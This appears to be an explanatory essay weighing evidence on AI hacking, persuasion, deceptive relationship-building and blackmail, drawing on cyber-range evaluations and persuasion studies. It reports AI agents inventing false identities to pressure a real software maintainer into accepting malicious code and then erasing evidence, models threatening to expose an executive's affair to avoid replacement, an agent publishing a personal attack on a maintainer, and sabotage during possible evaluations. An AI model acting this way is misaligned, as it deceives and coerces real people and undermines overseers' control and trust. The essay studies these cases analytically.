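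The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed. It found each one at least once, and the researchers concluded that its main difficulty was recognising where a weakness might be, not using it. If so, the professionals still had some advantage in knowing where to look. But the researchers made only one attempt at each level of hint, and the results were erratic. For one weakness, ARTEMIS succeeded when told only which machine to examine and failed when given the most detailed hint.

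The test also differed from a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Most professional tests take one or two weeks, which gives people longer to use what they find. Only ten professionals took part, so another group could have produced a noticeably different ranking.

### Longer attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether AI models can carry out attacks with many stages. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed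 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The rise from three to six could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. A second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The earlier version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

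AISI also estimates how quickly models are progressing on shorter, separate tasks. It works out how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

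These figures are approximate. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could not show where it would start to fail. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which made the models easier to compare but understated what they could do.

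### The Critical rating and a harder network

OpenAI rates its models by how much damage they could do in cybersecurity, and its highest rating is Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached that level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach it. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

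OpenAI was judging its own product and might gain from a reputation for building powerful models, though the rating also committed it to stronger safeguards. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports more mixed results. The model succeeded every time in two groups of single tasks, attacking simulated networks and finding and exploiting flaws. But it scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as the 51% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

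On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route through the network, so the model had to find its own way to take control of the company's research systems. AISI had spent five months building the range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

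GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took a little over five hours.

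Twelve successes in 12 attempts would be unlikely if the model's true success rate were much below 100%. At a rate of 78%, the chance would be 0.78^12, or about 5%. However, all 12 attempts were on the same network, so they show how reliable the model is on that network but don't measure how many others it could defeat.

According to AISI, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. The people Inverse quoted had expressed confidence in human hackers partly because they thought machines couldn't do research, but the Astra models apparently succeeded by doing research. They had no internet access, so they had to rely on their training and what they could learn from the network itself. Lampinen's programs did something similar, but OpenAI's models had not learned from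 records alone.

Nobody has reported how a team of professionals would do on Zero Energy. The closest human comparison is a review of its design by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays another site's summary that the reviewers found no complete route to the target. If that is right, the models found something that experienced people had missed, but checking a design differs from spending days trying to break in.

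### What a simulated network leaves out

AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the Astra models from helping with attacks. Some Windows protections were also off because they did not work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small and lacked the cloud services and forgotten old machines found in most companies. Old machines would probably help an intruder, though, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks.

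The most important thing missing from these tests is people trying to stop the attack. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody responded to alerts. If each step of a 32-step attack had a 5% chance of attracting a defender who would shut the intruder out, an intruder who made no technical mistakes would finish only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). With a 1% chance at each step, the intruder would finish about 72% of the time. Getting slightly better at avoiding attention could therefore matter more than getting much better at finding flaws.

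Irregular's figures suggest that models have improved less at evading detection than at other parts of intrusion. It is harder to say whether people still have the advantage without knowing how professionals would score on the same tests. Human intruders also get caught, and a machine that finishes in five hours gives defenders less time than one that takes two days. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the Zero Energy results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British organisations by themselves.

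Attacks on real organisations would be better evidence, but outsiders usually learn little about how they happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" could mean that a program ran the whole attack or only helped someone write an email.

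The tests with a long attack or a real network also let the intruder start with some access. Lin and colleagues gave everyone a student account and banned phishing. The Last Ones began with the intruder already inside the network. Zero Energy was meant to begin outside, but a setup mistake let the models reach internal systems directly, although they still had no passwords. Real intruders often get their first access from an employee, but the simulated companies had no employees who could give away a password or become suspicious and call the security team.

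## What machines have done at persuasion and threats

Researchers have also tried language models on people, mostly in tasks milder than fraud. There is far more evidence about persuasion than about threats.

### Changing minds in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well language models and skilled people persuade. Paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved the ratings, compared with the control group.

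| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

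The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they write. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims.

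This counts somewhat against the idea that persuasion depends on reading people. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. However, an argument about policy differs from a confidence trick, where much more may depend on what one listener privately hopes or fears. The experiment's rules also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which a fraudulent call centre would let its workers do.

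The participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. This suggests that a fraudster's false claims could also go unnoticed, although nobody had told these models to lie.

In a separate experiment, participants talked to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the model increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

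Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about donating. This fading matters a great deal to a political campaign, but a fraudster only needs the victim to stay convinced until the payment goes through. A bigger difference from fraud is that these participants had agreed to talk to a stranger and could lose at most £1.

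### Winning trust under a false identity

In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested deception more directly by sending phishing emails to volunteers. Emails that a language model researched and wrote by itself drew about as many clicks as emails written by human experts. But a click is only the first step in a fraud, and a single email doesn't require keeping up a false identity.

In romance-baiting, criminals spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text message, then steer the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of whom traffickers had forced to do the work. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, using scripts and detailed playbooks. Senior staff then took over to get the money. Boiler rooms divide the work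 similarly.

All 34 insiders interviewed about AI, from late 2024 onwards, said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. None described a program that conducted a whole relationship, and they said the main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper. They said people stayed in charge of the last stage because it required improvisation and close attention to the victim's emotions. They know the work, but they had not tested that judgement by trying a machine at this stage.

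Gressel and colleagues then tested the trust-building stage. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was a program built on two language models. It waited before answering, made small typing mistakes, kept summaries of earlier days, and had instructions to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% complied with the program's request and 18% with the human partner's. The volunteers also reported more trust in the program, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

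The app result is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because only about ten people installed the program's app and about four installed the human partner's. Every volunteer had both partners, and if the two were equally persuasive, a gap at least this wide would still appear between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The partners also recommended different apps, which could explain some of the gap. The human partners were university employees with six hours' training and a playbook, so the program might not have outdone someone with months of practice.

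The program made mistakes that Landgrebe and Smith would have expected to expose it. For example, it forgot a volunteer's name and introduced itself a second time, but people accepted its excuses. Some suspected for a while that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them decided they weren't.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was a program, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but if the program had been indistinguishable from a person, only about half would have guessed right. Like most fraud victims, the people it deceived had no reason to compare it with anyone.

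### False identities and a real maintainer

In these experiments, researchers had told the program to persuade someone or to pose as a human. In July 2026, AISI was surprised to find programs deceiving people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of two hacking exercises, in which the models had open access to the internet and some of their developers' safeguards were off. In 10 of the runs, models went beyond the exercise and affected, or tried to affect, real people and organisations. They took 19 such actions, 17 of which were by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

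In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project to solve its exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. Straight Arrow News' *What is ‘Social Engineering?’* reports that an agent wrote in Danish to a Danish-speaking maintainer to be more convincing. According to The Record, when a user publicly identified the malware, the agent removed the evidence from the code's history, claimed it had included the material by accident, and timed further fake endorsements to look independent.

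The maintainer refused the code. The agent had researched its target, kept up a false story and recovered from a challenge, all of which human social engineers describe as central to their work, but it had not done these things well enough to fool this person. One refusal is very weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work. People who review code for public projects also have more reason than most to be suspicious.

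By my count, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about a fifth) included at least one of these actions. This rate is a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe that the exercise could not be solved within its rules, though AISI found similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

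Nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive people, and AISI's technical report calls social engineering a recognised part of hacking. The computer scientist Stephen Casper objected to the claim that the models "went rogue". He compared the test to a zoo with open enclosures and no keepers in sight, according to Straight Arrow News. It is also unclear how far the agent understood that the maintainer was a real person. It may at times have taken him for part of the exercise.

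### Producing a threat, choosing to make one, and succeeding

A program can produce a threat if it can write a message that the recipient would understand as one. It chooses to make a threat if it sends one without being told to, when it could have done something else. It succeeds if a real victim gives in. People can also have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a crime novelist may write an excellent blackmail letter but never think of sending one, and may be very bad at actual blackmail.

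The best-known experiment mostly tests whether models choose to blackmail. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the work, each model had the job of promoting American industry and could read and send the firm's email. The model learned that the firm was changing its aims and was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair.

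Every model threatened to expose the affair in at least some runs. In *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Nolan (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

The researchers had deliberately made the alternatives unattractive. For instance, the models learned that the people who could reverse the decision were unavailable and would not change their minds anyway. Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced a choice between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers more options. *Good Models, Bad Choices* draws a reassuring conclusion from the skill the team needed to produce this behaviour. That is a fair point about how often models would blackmail anyone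 in ordinary use, but it doesn't bear on whether they could.

The experiment's scoring measured little of the skill involved in blackmail. Another language model classified each response as an attempt at blackmail or not, and a simple text search checked the email address and looked for threatening words. A clumsy threat could count as much as a frightening one. The executive was fictional, so the experiment did not test whether a threat would have worked.

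The scenario also removed much of the blackmailer's work, because it put the secret in the firm's email and gave the model something to demand in return. An affair is such a standard example of a damaging secret that recognising it as one does not test Collins's doubt that machines can keep up with changing norms.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from a series of organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Claude drafted the demands and helped work out how much to ask for by estimating what the victims might pay. But a person had chosen the crime, and we can't tell from the demands how many victims paid. Even if some did, it would be hard to separate Claude's skill from the criminal's.

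In the other case, no one is known to have asked the AI to pressure anyone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. The agent was trying to coerce a real person, but this was not typical blackmail, because it published the damaging material instead of offering to keep it quiet.

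Researchers have measured how often models choose to make a threat in fictional settings, and have roughly checked that models can produce one. None of this work measured how often a machine's threats succeed against real victims, and an ethical experiment could hardly put people in real fear of exposure. Researchers might instead have volunteers bargain over an invented secret and a small sum of real money, with a person making the threats in some games and a program in others. This would test bargaining fairly well, but would barely test the effect of shame.

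### Where the models learned it

Anthropic later investigated why its models had resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, other training had encouraged it, or safety training had left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations with a user, with no examples of a model acting through tools such as email.

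They suggest that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Anthropic wrote in a post, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The best evidence for this comes from changing the models' training text. The researchers trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind. In a related test about sabotaging research, a model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its behaviour depended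 partly on which character it adopted. These results show that training text can change the behaviour, but they don't prove that science fiction originally caused it.

Explanations also worked better than examples. Training a model on thousands of examples of an AI turning down a similar temptation reduced its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

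According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the original test. The models' behavior has changed, but there is no sign that they have lost the ability to blackmail. In a sample of reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues published, a retrained model works out how the affair could be used to stop the executive, then rejects the idea as wrong. A score of zero also does not rule out misconduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

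If Anthropic's explanation is right, a model can learn from text, without practising blackmail, to recognise that a secret gives it leverage over someone and to write a threat that uses it. This supports the person in the online exchange who thought that reading would teach a machine a lot about manipulation. Whether reading would also teach a machine to judge a particular victim well remains unclear.

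### Understanding, role-play and skill

Some philosophers would deny that any of these programs had a skill, however well they did. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the characters the instructions call for, and passes them back. His answers read like those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand a language merely by running a program, because it too only handles symbols according to their shape.

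A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say the man would then be running a second mind he has no access to. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

Suppose the slips of paper contain the fictional firm's emails, translated into Chinese. The man follows the instructions and passes out a message threatening to expose the executive's affair. He wouldn't know that he had threatened anyone, but an executive who read Chinese would be just as frightened. Searle's argument, like Block's about the lookup table, therefore has no bearing on the harm.

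The story also doesn't support the claim that no algorithm could do a blackmailer's work. The story's premise is that a book of rules can produce everything a fluent speaker would write. Someone who accepts it has already granted that the performance is computable, and is arguing only about whether it involves understanding.

Anthropic's findings are closer to the view that a language model is playing a part. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing the kinds of characters that appear in its training text. On this view, a model that threatens someone to avoid replacement is continuing a story in which the AI character wants to survive, and the model itself need not want to.

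This account explains several details of the blackmail experiment well. The emails put a looming shutdown, a hidden affair and a single culprit into one short sequence, as a thriller would. The account would also explain why the AI's name made a difference in the sabotage test, and why removing the threat nearly always removed the blackmail, since the story then has no crisis. But that last result also fits a model that really did want to protect its goals, because it would have had no reason for blackmail once the threat was gone.

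A model may also be playing a part when it treats a scenario as a possible test. In a different scenario, about secretly sabotaging an experiment, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It carried out the sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, we can't tell whether treating the scenario as a possible test made any difference.

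Shanahan and his co-authors themselves warned that a system only playing the part of something with a survival instinct could do real harm if it had access to email or other tools. A system that is playing a part can also have real skill. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, but a con artist's work consists largely of saying the right things in the right order, so someone who could play that part convincingly with any victim would be a con artist.

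The hard part is succeeding "with any victim", which suggests a more useful test. Ryle pointed out that when a marksman hits the bull's-eye once, we look at his other shots before deciding whether it was luck. By this test, a program has a skill if it reliably succeeds in new cases of the right kind, whatever is going on inside it. A critic may reply, correctly, that reliable success still isn't understanding, but must then explain what understanding adds if the program does as well without it whenever the situation changes.

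By this standard, the models in Hackenburg's experiments are skilled at persuading strangers by text. They did better than people on all ten policies and with nearly every group of participants the researchers examined. The evidence for skill at building false relationships is promising but limited, since it comes from 22 people over one week.

The blackmail experiment is the weakest evidence of skill. Its 96% rate measures how often a model sent a threat in one carefully arranged situation. The experiment gave the model the compromising material and did not test whether the threat would work.

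### Whether a program can commit blackmail

Berman defines blackmail partly by motive, which also makes it difficult to call any of this blackmail. If nobody agrees on whether a language model has intentions, it may seem impossible to say whether it has blackmailed anyone.

One answer is to use "intention" to mean only that a system's actions depend on a goal. The models threatened the executive when this might have prevented their replacement, and almost never did when there was nothing to prevent. Many of them also wrote beforehand that the affair would give them leverage. Lynch and colleagues warn that such written reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour, but the evidence that the threats depended on a goal doesn't rely on what the models wrote.

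Berman's method of inferring the motive from the offer itself also works in this thin sense. A model that offers silence in exchange for its own survival gives the same evidence of motive as a person who offers silence for money. But the inference requires that there be a motive to discover, and Searle would deny that the model has one.

It therefore seems reasonable to say that a program has made a blackmail threat if its message had the structure of one and the program wouldn't have sent it without a goal that the threat would serve. These experiments can't establish the much stronger claim that the program is guilty of blackmail. If a person directs the program, as in the campaign that Anthropic reported, that person's intention is enough to make it a crime. If nobody does, as when Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer, a court might care less about what the program meant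 than about whether the people running it should have expected such behavior.
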